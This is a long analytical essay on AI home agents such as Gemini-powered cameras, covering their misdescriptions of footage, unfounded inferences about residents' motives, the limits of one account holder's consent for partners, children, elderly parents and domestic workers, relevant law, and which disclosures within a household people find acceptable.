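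9to5Google's reviewer had similar trouble. When his wife took out the trash, Gemini described her as placing a package on the porch. Halfway through an event, it started calling his leaf blower a rake. He also cited a more worrying case from The Verge, in which a homeowner walked past the camera with a shotgun and Gemini called it a garden tool. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* reports that Gemini mistook a neighbor's water bottle for a jump rope. Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review* judged Gemini really bad at interpreting footage, though Whitwam and SlashGear both found most of its descriptions accurate.

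The daily summary, Home Brief, inherits these mistakes. Whitwam explains that Gemini compiles it from the clip descriptions, so if one mentions a deer, the summary probably will too. Whitwam's summaries also described people walking in and out of rooms that don't exist. A summary is more likely to contain a mistake than a single alert is. If each description were 95% likely to be right and the errors were independent, a summary of 20 descriptions would have a 64% chance of inheriting at least one error (1 − 0.95^20).

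Turning clips into a story also adds errors. The model has to infer whether "a person" in the hall and "a person" in the garden are the same person, and what happened between recordings. Even the word "after" can suggest a cause. "Maya cried after Ruth came in" may be true about the timing but still lead Dan to think that Ruth upset her.

Google has since worked on the problem. Google (2026) lists fixes from December 2025 that help its cameras tell cats from dogs at a distance and improve how Home Brief describes people whose faces are not visible. In April 2026 it revised the descriptions again to make them more accurate. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reported in November that users can now also search for sounds, such as by asking when glass broke in the hallway. The descriptions have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how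 much because Google's notes give no error rates. The 2025 reviewers didn't count the errors in the descriptions either, so there is no baseline for a later test.

Whitwam could easily recognize the summary's mistake about the deer because he knew he had dogs. If the summary had wrongly described his partner as tense, he could not have checked this as easily, because replaying the clip would only have shown him the same face that the model had misread.

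### From events to motives

Google advises people who set up automations to describe only what the camera can clearly see, which rules out motives. In 2024 Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson showed three leading models 928 videos from Ring home cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models almost always answered that there was no crime or that they couldn't tell, although 39% of the videos showed a crime. Yet they recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos. Newer models are surely better at describing such footage, but a video of a man trying a door handle may not contain enough information to tell whether he is a burglar or a guest at the wrong house.

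An agent doesn't always have to infer relationships, because the account holder can state them. Since May 2026, Gemini's voice assistant has used facts the user saves, such as the nanny's name, to answer questions like when the nanny came home. A saved fact is more reliable than a guess about who someone is based on how often she visits, but it doesn't show how two people get on.

Suppose Dan's agent records Maya crying in the kitchen after two phone calls and coming home late twice, all within two weeks. Dan asks whether something is going on with her, and the agent replies: "Maya has been upset after phone calls and has been staying out late. She may be hiding something." The agent inferred most of this answer from what its sensors recorded.

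| Words in the report | What the sensors recorded |
|---|---|
| "Maya has been upset" | Tears on camera twice, and the sound of crying |
| "after phone calls" | A phone at her ear a few minutes earlier |
| "has been staying out late" | The front door opening at 8:10 one evening and 8:40 on another |
| "She may be hiding something" | Nothing |

The microphone doesn't help much when an agent's descriptions leave out speech, as Google's do. The agent would report Maya's tears without the words that might explain them.

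Many explanations fit what the agent recorded. Maya may be visiting her ill father in the hospital after work, or she may be about to lose her job. She may be talking to a therapist, in which case the tears could be a good sign. She may be having an affair, or she may be afraid of Dan and asking a friend for help. The calls and the late evenings may also be unrelated. Each explanation would lead to roughly the same recordings, so the recordings barely help to choose between them. A language model that picks one anyway is relying on what usually happens in such stories, and its training text may well mention affairs more often than delayed trains.

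Two late evenings may be a coincidence. If Maya comes home late on one working day in ten, for unrelated reasons, she will be late at least twice in about a quarter of two-week periods.

The motive also makes the report more persuasive but less likely to be true. Adding a claim to a story can never make the whole story more likely to be true, but people often judge that it does. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. In one version, 85% rated it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Dan may likewise find "late because she is hiding something" more believable than "late", and a controlling partner might treat such a report as proof.

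### Mood sensing for people who want it

Mood sensing can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues hoped it would allow earlier treatment of depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. According to Robohub, Katabi also planned to add emotion detection to her company Emerald's device for detecting falls among older people. People also often misread each other's moods, and few would say they should stop trying to read them.

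There is some evidence that imperfect emotion recognition can help. Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomized trial of 71 children with autism in JAMA Pediatrics in 2019. Some of the children used smart glasses at home that recognized family members' facial expressions and gave the child a cue. They improved more on a standard measure of social skills than the children who received only their usual care. The glasses had the weaknesses that Barrett described, but the families had chosen to use them, and a parent could correct a wrong cue on the spot.

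Maya might want something similar, such as a private diary that compares her moods with her sleep. Telling the agent what she was feeling would probably make it more accurate, as it did for the participants in the MIT study. She could also fix its mistakes. If the diary recorded that she had cried on Sunday evening when she had only been chopping onions, she could delete the entry.

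## Consent: whether one resident can agree for the others

Maya could correct her diary because it belonged to her, but the home agent belongs to Dan, and the only agreement to its use is the one he gave when he accepted the terms during setup. Many people think that is enough. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a domestic worker explained why only the worker's father could manage the family's cameras: "My dad bought it and has the only admin permissions." *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) quotes an employer in Jordan who said that, unless the law prohibited cameras in his home, "I have the right to use them however I see fit."

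Dan could make a fuller case. He pays for the home and the equipment, and he is responsible for what happens there. He chooses the locks and the heating without asking permission, though they affect everybody too. Anyone who dislikes the cameras can tell him or stay away. Whatever the agent learns stays in the family, who already know most of it.

Bystanders often accept part of this argument. For *I would have to evaluate their objections* (2021), Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues held five focus groups and then surveyed 386 American adults. One respondent thought it wasn't a visitor's place to decide which devices friends or relatives use. Some focus group participants believed both that nobody should be watched without consent and that owners may install whatever they like at home, and admitted that these views conflict.

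### What valid consent requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a demanding standard for consent. Consent must be informed, so the person knows what the system collects and why, and free, so they can refuse without suffering for it. It must also be specific to a purpose and as easy to withdraw as it was to give. The GDPR often lets an organization process data on another legal ground, so a recording made without consent isn't automatically illegal. But these four conditions are still a good test of whether somebody has really agreed.

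Maya knows about the cameras and may have welcomed the one at the front door, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let the agent infer from a radar sensor and a grocery list that she might be pregnant. She also can't withdraw her consent to the doorbell camera without Dan's help, because she has no access to the settings.

Leo's parents make many decisions for him, but Dan is only one of his two parents, so Dan's permission may not be enough even for Leo. The GDPR lets each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to an online service's use of their data. At 15, Leo could consent in France but not in Germany. A parent's permission may make the use of Leo's data lawful, but it doesn't show that Leo agreed.

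Ruth is an adult, and her son cannot make her decisions just because she is 78. But she may not know that the speaker she enjoys and the camera in the hall are one system, and she needs that information to decide. If she later developed dementia, then under English law, her capacity to decide would depend on whether she could understand and weigh this particular decision. If she could not, anyone deciding for her would have to act in her best interests, which may differ from what Dan finds convenient.

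Ana depends on Dan for her wages. European data protection regulators doubt that employees can refuse workplace cameras without feeling pressure, so they rarely accept that an employee's consent is freely given. A friend of Leo's who stays the night hasn't seen a setup screen or a contract, and he can't agree to a radar sensor he doesn't know is there.

Dan's own consent may not be well informed either. *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 200 owners of smart-home devices and 100 people who had never owned one. Of the owners, 70% understood their own devices' data practices only partly or not at all. Although 55% recognized that bystanders have privacy rights in the owner's home, 80% would not tell them what types of data the devices collect. An owner like Dan would struggle to inform Ana properly even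 if he wanted to.

### Why Dan's choice exposes Maya

Dan owns the camera, but the footage is largely about other people, which he overlooks when he compares the agent with locks and heating. In 2013 Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia coined the term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's choice exposes another. An early example was the Facebook app that collected data about a user's friends when only the user had installed it. A home agent likewise collects data about people in a kitchen when only one resident has installed it.

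Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Suppose the agent is worth $50 a month to Dan and costs him $20, so he buys it, but each of the four bystanders would want $15 a month to accept it. The total cost is then $80 a month, $30 more than the benefit, but Dan pays only $20 of it.

Interdependence also limits what a bystander can achieve by opting out alone. If Maya persuades Dan to exclude her, the agent might stop storing her face and name but still record when Dan, Leo, Ruth and Ana come and go. If the log shows all four out when the kettle switches on at 11:00, Maya is probably at home. One of Cobb and colleagues' respondents noticed a similar problem with smart speakers that ignore a particular voice, because the other half of the conversation may still reveal what that person said.

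Manufacturers mostly make the problem the customer's responsibility. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) reports a manual review of the privacy policies of 20 leading brands of home cameras and video doorbells, chosen from about 100. All 20 fully covered the customer's side, including what the devices collect and how to delete it. Eleven clearly acknowledged that the devices may collect data about bystanders, five did so partly, and four did not.

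The results were worse on whether a bystander would receive any notice or have a way to object. Of the 20 policies, 12 had nothing on this and the other eight earned only partial credit. Google's policy for its Nest cameras earned partial credit because it states that owners may need to put up a notice or obtain consent, but it provides no mechanism for doing so.

Three years earlier, Alshehri and colleagues checked 17 devices and found that the policies for 15 didn't mention bystanders. The two samples differ, but companies seem to have started writing about bystanders, usually to disclaim responsibility for them. Google tells its customers, "You (not Nest) are responsible" for complying with the law. Customers of the camera maker EZVIZ "warrant" that they have the approval of anyone else whose information they submit. If Dan accepted terms like these, he promised a company, in Ana's absence,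 that she had agreed.

The pattern extends beyond Western brands. In *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the policies and settings of 49 apps from Apple's store in mainland China, 36 of which could operate cameras. Nineteen policies covered sharing data with other users, usually members of the household, but no app gave people without an account a way to consent, receive notice or delete their data. Neither the policies nor the settings dealt with visitors. In one app, the main user could change another household member's permissions without that person's agreement.

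China's privacy law doesn't limit its protection to account holders, so the apps' designers can't blame the omission on the law. The policies are also a poor way to inform anybody, since the researchers estimate that an adult would take about an hour to read an average one.

All 49 of these policies also allowed companies to share personal data with outside business partners and service providers, and with the police when the law requires it. Dan therefore can't promise that the data will stay in the family, even if he intends to keep Maya's evenings private, because a company holds the recordings on its servers.

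### What it costs to object or leave

Dan's claim that others can object is partly true. Cobb and colleagues asked people whether they would turn off or move a device that made someone uncomfortable, and most said they would if they lived with that person.

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
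| Someone working in the home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbor | 29% | 16% | 55% |

Maya would have a better chance than Ana, whose livelihood is at stake. Only 21% of respondents would make the change for all four groups. They were also answering about an imagined request, which is easier to grant than a real one, and people rarely make real ones. Six of the 386 respondents described negotiating with a device owner. Thirty-three had unplugged, muted or covered a device in their own home, but only six had done so at a friend's or relative's. The questions about past actions were optional, so the true numbers are probably higher, but the gap suggests that people are less likely to interfere with a device in someone else's home.

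Many of the owners who answered "it depends" wanted to hear the reason first. This can force a person to give up some privacy to keep the rest, even if the request sounds fair. If Ana wants the kitchen camera off at four o'clock because she injects insulin then, she has to tell her employer about her diabetes. Refusing to explain may make her look suspicious, and one focus group participant worried that merely raising a privacy concern has that effect.

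Owners and bystanders may also want to negotiate different things. In Alshehri and colleagues' survey, 90% of owners were more willing to negotiate over sharing data than over collecting or storing it, while almost all bystanders wanted to negotiate collection as well. If Maya is bothered that Dan has the footage, an offer not to share it won't resolve her objection.

Leaving is even harder for people who live in the home. In 1748, David Hume argued against philosophers who thought that citizens consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by failing to jump into the sea. To escape the cameras, Maya would have to leave her partner, and Ruth, at 78, would have to find another home. Leo can't legally or practically set up a home of his own. If Maya was afraid to object because of what Dan might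 do, her silence would be even weaker evidence of consent.

Domestic workers can in principle leave a monitored home, but some feel they have little choice. He, Lei and colleagues recently interviewed 18 nannies, carers and cleaners who worked in British homes. All of them regularly encountered AI-driven devices, such as cameras that detect crying, both at work and at home. Several felt unable to refuse a job with intrusive monitoring because they might lose their income or their visa, or because an agency might blacklist them. He, Lei and colleagues conclude that such workers' consent was "largely nominal."

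The workers also often lacked the information to consent. One live-in nanny found cameras in her bedroom, although her contract had not mentioned any in the house. Other workers' contracts mentioned "CCTV" or "security systems" but not that the cameras might also interpret sounds and behavior. Another worker, who could not withdraw her data by resigning, found a previous employee's name still stored in a smart speaker and wondered what it would keep about her.

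Some objections succeeded. One worker got a camera moved from a bedroom to the living room, and got something done about another that covered a bathroom. Other employers refused even to turn a camera around. The workers didn't reject monitoring altogether. One thought footage could settle a disagreement with a child about what had happened, and some felt safer when they and the employer had explicitly agreed on how the cameras would be used. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists and did not interview employers, so the study can't show how common each experience is. But it shows that people in Ana's position may be willing to accept cameras on clear terms and still have no real chance to negotiate those terms.

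Refusal is more dangerous in Jordan, where the sponsorship system prevents migrant domestic workers from resigning, changing employers or leaving the country without their employer's written approval. Albayaydh and colleagues compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, before and after the country's first data protection law took effect. The interviewees included workers, employers, officials and activists. One worker said of a camera, "Nobody asked me," and another said, "I cannot say anything."

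In 2022, employers mostly defended cameras as a safety measure. By 2025, several were also arguing that the new law allowed them, because it did not clearly cover private homes. Their reasoning is easy to follow, since the person who controls a home will decide how an unclear law applies there. Only seven or eight workers took part in each round, so the apparent decline in open resistance is tentative.

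### The household exemption

EU and UK law have a similar gap because the household exemption covers purely personal or household activity. The exemption is reasonable, since without it people would need a legal basis to keep a personal address book.

The EU Court of Justice limited the household exemption from data protection law in the Ryneš case of December 2014. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had installed a camera after repeated attacks on his family and property. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court held that using a camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely household activity, because the camera points outward from the private setting. Ryneš therefore had to comply with data protection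 law, but he could still argue that the law allowed the filming because he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family.

An English county court judge reached a similar result in Fairhurst v Woodard in 2021. Mary Fairhurst had complained about her neighbor Jon Woodard's Ring doorbell and cameras. The judge thought Woodard's interest in preventing crime could justify the doorbell's video of people passing, but not microphones that could pick up conversation about 20 meters away. County court judgments don't bind other courts, though Liu and colleagues describe the case as an important precedent.

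Both cases protected people outside the house. The same reasoning covers Dan's doorbell camera if it films the street, but probably not his kitchen camera, although the kitchen camera records far more intimate things. The law may therefore give a stranger on the pavement stronger rights against Dan than it gives Maya in the kitchen.

The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the service, but the company may have fewer duties to Maya than she would expect. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on a "processor", who handles it on the controller's instructions. Ring, among others, describes its customer as the controller and itself as the processor. If that is right and Dan is exempt, nobody has a clear duty to tell Maya what the system holds about her. A company that also uses the footage for its own purposes,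 such as improving its models, becomes a controller for that use.

Neither Ryneš nor Fairhurst settles Ana's position. Dan could argue that checking on his son's nanny is part of family life, and she could reply that supervising an employee is not a *purely* personal activity. British employers must tell domestic workers about monitoring and explain its purpose, according to He and colleagues, but that is correct only if the exemption for purely personal activity doesn't apply.

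### Recording conversations in the United States

American law gives bystanders more protection from microphones than from cameras. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a private conversation if one party consents. About a dozen states are stricter, including California, which requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

Under the federal rule, the person who consents has to be part of the conversation, though people often assume the owner's consent is enough. If Dan is at work while Ana talks to Leo in the kitchen, Dan is not a party to the conversation, even though he owns the microphone. Courts have considered whether the home is an exception. In 1974 a federal appeals court rejected a wife's claim against her husband, who had tapped their home telephone, because it thought Congress had not meant the Act to apply within a marriage. Most other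 courts disagreed, and in 2003 the Eleventh Circuit, which had inherited the ruling as precedent, overruled it.

Several courts make an exception for parents, who can consent for a minor child when they have good reason to think that recording is necessary for the child's welfare, such as when they suspect abuse. That would not obviously justify recording Leo every afternoon. Courts may also infer consent when people know that a device is recording them and keep talking. If Dan tells Ana about the microphone and she keeps talking, a court may treat that as consent, even though her job requires her to talk to Leo.

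The Wiretap Act protects conversations, so it doesn't cover silent video. States generally forbid secret filming in places such as bathrooms, but an employer can usually film a nanny in the living room without asking. A home agent that describes silent footage could report on Ana's whole afternoon without recording any speech.

### A nanny under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The Act's introductory text distinguishes inferring an emotion, as when an agent concludes "Ana is in a good mood," from detecting an obvious expression, as when it reports "Ana is smiling."

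If Ana worked in a nursery, her employer could not use such a system on her. Dan's house is also her workplace in the ordinary sense, and the European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly. But the Act's duties do not apply to individuals who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. It is unclear whether employing a nanny counts as such an activity, and the household exemption leaves the same question open.

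The ban also applies to suppliers, but only if they supply a system for the specific purpose of inferring emotions at work. A company that sells a mood feature to families could argue it had no such purpose. Ana might then have no protection against either the supplier or Dan. The better reading is that Dan is acting as an employer when he assesses her work, but no court has confirmed this.

On that reading, the ban would stop Dan's agent from inferring Ana's mood, but it would not apply to Maya, who is at home rather than at work. It also would not cover conclusions drawn only from written notes, such as a guess that Ana is unhappy, based on a note that she has started leaving promptly at six. An international convention on domestic workers requires respect for the privacy of those who live in, but the UK has not ratified it, and Ana does not live in. In most places, a partner or teenager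 has no clear legal right to refuse an indoor camera that the account holder uses only for family purposes.

### Whether asking everyone is practical

One objection to requiring unanimous consent is that it is impractical in a home. Dan can't hand a form to every plumber, and one reluctant relative could veto a system that everyone else wants. If each of the four bystanders independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would agree (0.8^4).

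That calculation assumes people must accept or reject the whole system. If a product lets them refuse individual sensors or inferences, each refusal takes less away from the other residents. Maya might accept the doorbell camera but refuse the bedroom radar, and Dan would lose only one sensor. Ruth might want the agent to notice a fall but not to count her visits to the bathroom.

A household can accommodate guests without negotiating with them. In Cobb and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents thought it very important to know what data nearby devices collect, and the same share wanted a chance to avoid the collection. Only 23% thought it very important that a solution respect social conventions, so most people would tolerate a slightly awkward announcement at the door.

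Designers have proposed many ways to protect bystanders. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on the subject and then checked what major manufacturers offered. The protections included recording lights, lens shutters, and zones that a camera won't film. Google's speakers had a guest mode that anyone could switch on by voice, without asking the owner, and that kept conversations with the assistant out of the owner's account. It is a good model because guests don't need an app, a password or an explanation, but it doesn't limit what cameras record.

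Saqib and colleagues found no sign that manufacturers were selling products with the features researchers have proposed to go further in sharing control, though they checked companies' web pages rather than the products themselves and may have missed some. Researchers have tested dashboards that show everyone which devices are active, and a handheld controller that lets a visitor switch off nearby sensors. Another proposal would require fingerprints from both husband and wife before either could use a device.

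Each design has drawbacks. A guest mode that starts automatically when a stranger arrives has to analyze the stranger's face first. Requiring everyone's approval to view a clip could keep the whole family from seeing it because one person hasn't checked their phone. Visitors may feel rude changing someone else's settings. The owners most likely to misuse a camera are also the least likely to buy one that other people can turn off, which is a reason to build such controls into every product rather than sell them as an option.

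A reasonable consent procedure would depend on the person. Dan could ask the people who live with him about each function when he adds it, and ask again when an update brings a new kind of inference. Ana should receive written terms before she takes the job, covering what the agent records and interprets and when Dan will delete it. One of the British workers suggested much the same, with deletion at the end of employment unless the worker chose otherwise. A guest should get a visible notice and a simple way to pause the sensors. When Dan can't ask, as with a plumber who arrives while he is out, that is a reason to collect less about the plumber rather than to assume consent.

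Some of the domestic workers whom He and colleagues interviewed are the account holders for cameras in their own homes. They tell visitors where the cameras are and point the cameras away from the neighbors. One put stickers on the front door to warn people about the doorbell camera, after seeing how employers recorded and stored footage without clear consent.

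## Appropriate disclosure between household members

A visitor who reads a sticker on the front door learns that there is a camera, but not who will hear about the visit. Residents who have agreed to a sensor also don't know who will hear about what it detects. Suppose Ruth has accepted a bedside radar in case she falls, and one night it detects her getting up four times. She may be happy for her doctor to know this but dismayed if a dinner guest finds out.

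Calling the fact "private" doesn't settle who should hear it, because people routinely tell a doctor things they would hide from an employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on this observation, which she called contextual integrity and set out in 2004. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Five parameters specify each norm, as *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains:

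- The subject is the person the information is about, here Ruth.
- The sender is whoever passes it on, here the home agent.
- The recipient is whoever receives it.
- The type of information here is how often someone gets up at night.
- The condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, is the terms on which the information moves. For example, Ruth may have agreed to it, or the recipient may have promised confidentiality.

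Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. A home agent often changes the sender and the condition together. Dan could always hear his mother, Ruth, on the landing if he was awake, or she could mention at breakfast that she had slept badly. With a home agent, he can ask from his office how she slept on every night of the past month, without her knowing.

### Five recipients for one fact

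If the agent notices that Ruth was up four times last night, Ruth is the least controversial person to tell, because she experienced it herself. But if the agent announces it over the kitchen speaker while Leo is in the room, Leo hears it too. Ruth may also not want a nightly count, since it could make her anxious about sleeping. The agent could keep the number until she asks for it.

Dan has a better claim to this information than most people, since he is Ruth's son and may be the one who gets up to help her. If Ruth has asked the agent to tell him about bad nights, there is no problem. But if he reads it in the evening summary because he is the account holder, he is receiving it because he pays for the subscription. Under the ordinary norms between a mother and her adult son, that doesn't entitle him to a count of her trips to the bathroom.

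Ana looks after Leo, so she doesn't need the full count. But she shares the house with Ruth in the afternoons, and it might help her to know that Ruth is tired and may want a nap. Telling her "Ruth slept badly" would be enough, if Ruth doesn't mind. If Dan had hired Ana to care for Ruth, knowing the full count could be part of her job.

The doctor can make the best use of the fact, and patients expect to tell doctors intimate things because doctors keep them confidential. Ruth could bring a month of records to an appointment, but the agent shouldn't send them without asking her. If the agent told Dan, it would be giving him information that the doctor would normally need Ruth's permission to share.

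A dinner guest who notices Ruth yawning may ask whether she is all right. Ruth can joke about her bad night if she likes, but the agent should not answer for her, even though its answer would be accurate and the guest means well.

### What 761 people found acceptable

These judgments about Ruth are plausible, but other people might disagree. Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, surveyed 761 American adults to test which disclosures about bystanders people accept. Each participant imagined being a device owner or a bystander in one of four situations: a shared rental, an Airbnb stay, a night at a friend's home, or domestic work. The researchers also varied the device (a camera, a speaker or a door lock in a common area) and whether the owner had mentioned it, explained it fully or said nothing about it.

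Participants then rated vignettes, or short imagined cases, on a five-point scale of acceptability. In one, a housemate called Jackie has installed a camera, and an outside company's employees receive video of the participant. The researchers varied the data format (video, audio or a log of how the bystander had used the device), the recipient and the purpose. They collected 33,674 ratings.

The recipient and the purpose of a disclosure had the largest effects on how acceptable people rated it. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a more accepting rating with the odds in a baseline case. A ratio below 1 means people found the disclosure less acceptable than the baseline.

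| Recipient or purpose | Baseline | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | Device owner | 0.41 |
| Manufacturer's employees | Device owner | 0.41 |
| Another company's employees | Device owner | 0.23 |
| Owner's friends, family or neighbors | Device owner | 0.18 |
| Investigating a crime | Safety of people in the home | 1.77 |
| Fixing or improving the device | Safety of people in the home | 0.50 |
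| Enforcing house rules | Safety of people in the home | 0.32 |
| Sharing a memory | Safety of people in the home | 0.25 |
| Recommending products or services | Safety of people in the home | 0.21 |
| Monitoring work | Safety of people in the home | 0.18 |

Frik and colleagues describe a ratio of 0.18 as "82% less acceptable", but the 82% is a drop in the odds, not in the share of people. If half of the ratings reached a given level of acceptance in the baseline case, a ratio of 0.18 would reduce that to about 15%.

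The owner's friends, relatives and neighbors were the least acceptable recipients, below even a government body. People seem to dislike gossip at least as much as official scrutiny. For Dan's household, this counts against an agent that chats to dinner guests, and against Dan forwarding the evening summary to his sister.

The combination of recipient and purpose also mattered, as contextual integrity predicts. Participants were more willing to share data with a government body for a criminal investigation, or with a manufacturer to fix a fault, than expected from the separate effects of recipient and purpose. The data's format mattered much less. Logs were slightly more acceptable than audio (odds ratio 1.19), and video was no different from audio.

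Whether the owner had told the bystander about the device made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that telling bystanders about a device does little to make an unwelcome disclosure acceptable. But each participant saw only one level of openness about the device, so the survey measured this effect less precisely than the effects of recipient and purpose.

People in the bystander role were somewhat less accepting overall than owners (odds ratio 0.78), but this difference was not statistically significant either. The differences were clearer when the researchers asked about sharing, storage and control.

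| View | In the owner role | In the bystander role |
|---|---|---|
| Owners may share bystanders' data | 44% | 25% |
| Deleting the data after a month is acceptable | 64% | 53% |
| Keeping it until the bystander asks for deletion is acceptable | 49% | 39% |
| Keeping it indefinitely is acceptable | 10% | 5% |
| Bystanders need no privacy controls | 12% | 6% |

People in the owner role also tended to accept owners receiving data to monitor work or to share a memory, while people in the bystander role did not. In a few cases, bystanders were more accepting than owners. For example, overnight guests accepted the use of door-lock data to enforce house rules, but hosts did not. Frik and colleagues suspect that guests feel obliged to accept such uses because they depend on their host's hospitality.

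The survey has two important gaps for a home like Dan's. The researchers left out families because others had already studied them. They also asked about recordings and logs rather than inferences, so nobody rated how acceptable it would be for an owner to hear that a housemate might be pregnant.

### Parents and teenagers

In *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020) visited 18 families, 54 people in all, and showed them storyboards of a voice agent in awkward situations. The participating children were between 12 and 21. In one kind of situation, a teenager asks the agent to tell his parents that he has been studying when he hasn't.

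Parents and children agreed that parents should have access to some of their children's information, and that children should have less access to their parents'. Those aged 12 to 14 overwhelmingly accepted this hierarchy. Those aged about 15 and older were more likely to want the same access as their parents, and parents also expected their own access to shrink as a child grew up. Leo is 15, so he and Dan could each find support for their position in this study.

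Many of the parents called detailed monitoring invasive and worried that it would stop their children from learning to make decisions, but several admitted that they would look if the information was there. One teenager could not imagine a mother having the chance to see a web history and "not taking it." Asking an agent takes less effort than picking up a child's phone and searching it. Luria and colleagues conclude that the best design may limit what parents can find out, even if they ask for everything.

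Parents would probably lose less from this than they fear. In 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and found that parents knew about their children's lives mainly because the children told them, and much less because the parents kept track of them. In 2013, Skyler Hawk and colleagues reported on 497 Dutch adolescents they had followed for three years. When the adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents tended to know less later on. Neither study involved a home agent, and children who are already in trouble may both hide more and attract more snooping. Still, if Leo stops talking to Dan because the agent reports on him, Dan may know when Leo came home but little else about his life.

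A reasonable agent could therefore answer only the question Dan asks. If he asks from work whether Leo got home safely, the agent can say "yes" without adding that Leo was forty minutes late, that a girl was with him or that he looked upset. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a teenager talks to an agent with a separate memory. That agent asks the teenager before it shares anything with the rest of the system, and involves the parents without permission only past a threshold the family has set, such as a mention of self-harm.

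The families in Luria's study also distinguished between people who live in a home and people who don't. One woman would let the agent tell her mother-in-law whether she was free at a particular time, but not show her the whole calendar. Several participants did not want the agent to look through a guest's data unless the guest asked it to.

Participants could not agree on how an agent should handle secrets. Some disliked both an agent that keeps a secret and an agent that hurts someone by revealing one, so they asked whose agent it was. The researchers interviewed each family together, so teenagers had to describe the privacy they wanted from their relatives while those relatives were present. Some may have asked for less privacy than they would have if interviewed alone.

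### Elderly parents and their adult children

Ruth's case reverses the usual order of authority, since the person asking for reports is her child. *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree* (Berridge, 2019) draws on interviews with 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and webcams. The children liked all three technologies more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers understood the technology and how important it was to involve them in the decision.

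One reason for the disagreement is that the two generations face different risks, as *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* points out. A report on his mother's night reassures Dan, but Ruth could lose her independence because of it. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about moving out of their homes. They also didn't want relatives to know when they were "entertaining", and insisted on being able to switch the monitoring off.

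Other older people want their children to know. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) showed storyboards to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people with memory problems, each paired with a family caregiver. In one story, an agent tells a daughter that her mother has not bathed for days. In another, a mother assures her son that stopping at a green light was a one-time mistake, and the agent interrupts to list two more driving errors from the same week.

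A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that her children would ask the agent about her driving and it would "rat you out." A 69-year-old man in the same group thought that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know." Caregivers wanted to decide who else the agent would tell. One man, whose father had lost the ability to manage his finances, did not want an agent to tell everybody about it. These were reactions to drawings, and people might feel differently about an actual report to a family member.

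*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested real reports with an older woman and her son. For three months, a system used data from her watch and home sensors to write a daily summary for both of them. Before the study started, she was willing to share anything with him. Both kept reading the summaries, but she soon found problems she had not anticipated.

One summary described the mother as having "remained mostly sedentary" and consisted largely of accurate sentences about her moving around the kitchen. She had also been out walking her dog, and she worried that her son would think she never left the house. She also feared that her heart-rate readings would alarm him, but he was unconcerned. The study included only one mother and son, so it can't show how common such worries are, but it shows that people may not know what they are agreeing to until they have read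 a few reports about themselves.

"Ruth was up four times" could mislead Dan in the same way. He might imagine her wandering the house at night, confused, when she was checking the score of a cricket match in Australia. If Ruth saw the sentence before he did, she could add the reason or delete the sentence.

Adult children also have reasons to want less information about their parents. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* reports interviews with adults who have no siblings. Some thought privacy unnecessary between close relatives, but many would put a parent's wishes first, and one compared constant sharing to life in a boarding school. A man quoted in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* had installed a camera in his mother's room to check on her condition, and was uncomfortable when he found himself watching her change her clothes.

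### Speaking when others can hear

When an agent speaks aloud to the right person, someone else nearby can overhear. In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) studied this with a small robot that taught Japanese words to 40 adults. Partway through the lesson, a stranger, or in some cases an acquaintance, came in and sat about two meters away. The robot then made two rude remarks about the learner's pronunciation and handwriting. The researchers had scripted both remarks, which did not depend on how well the learner had done.

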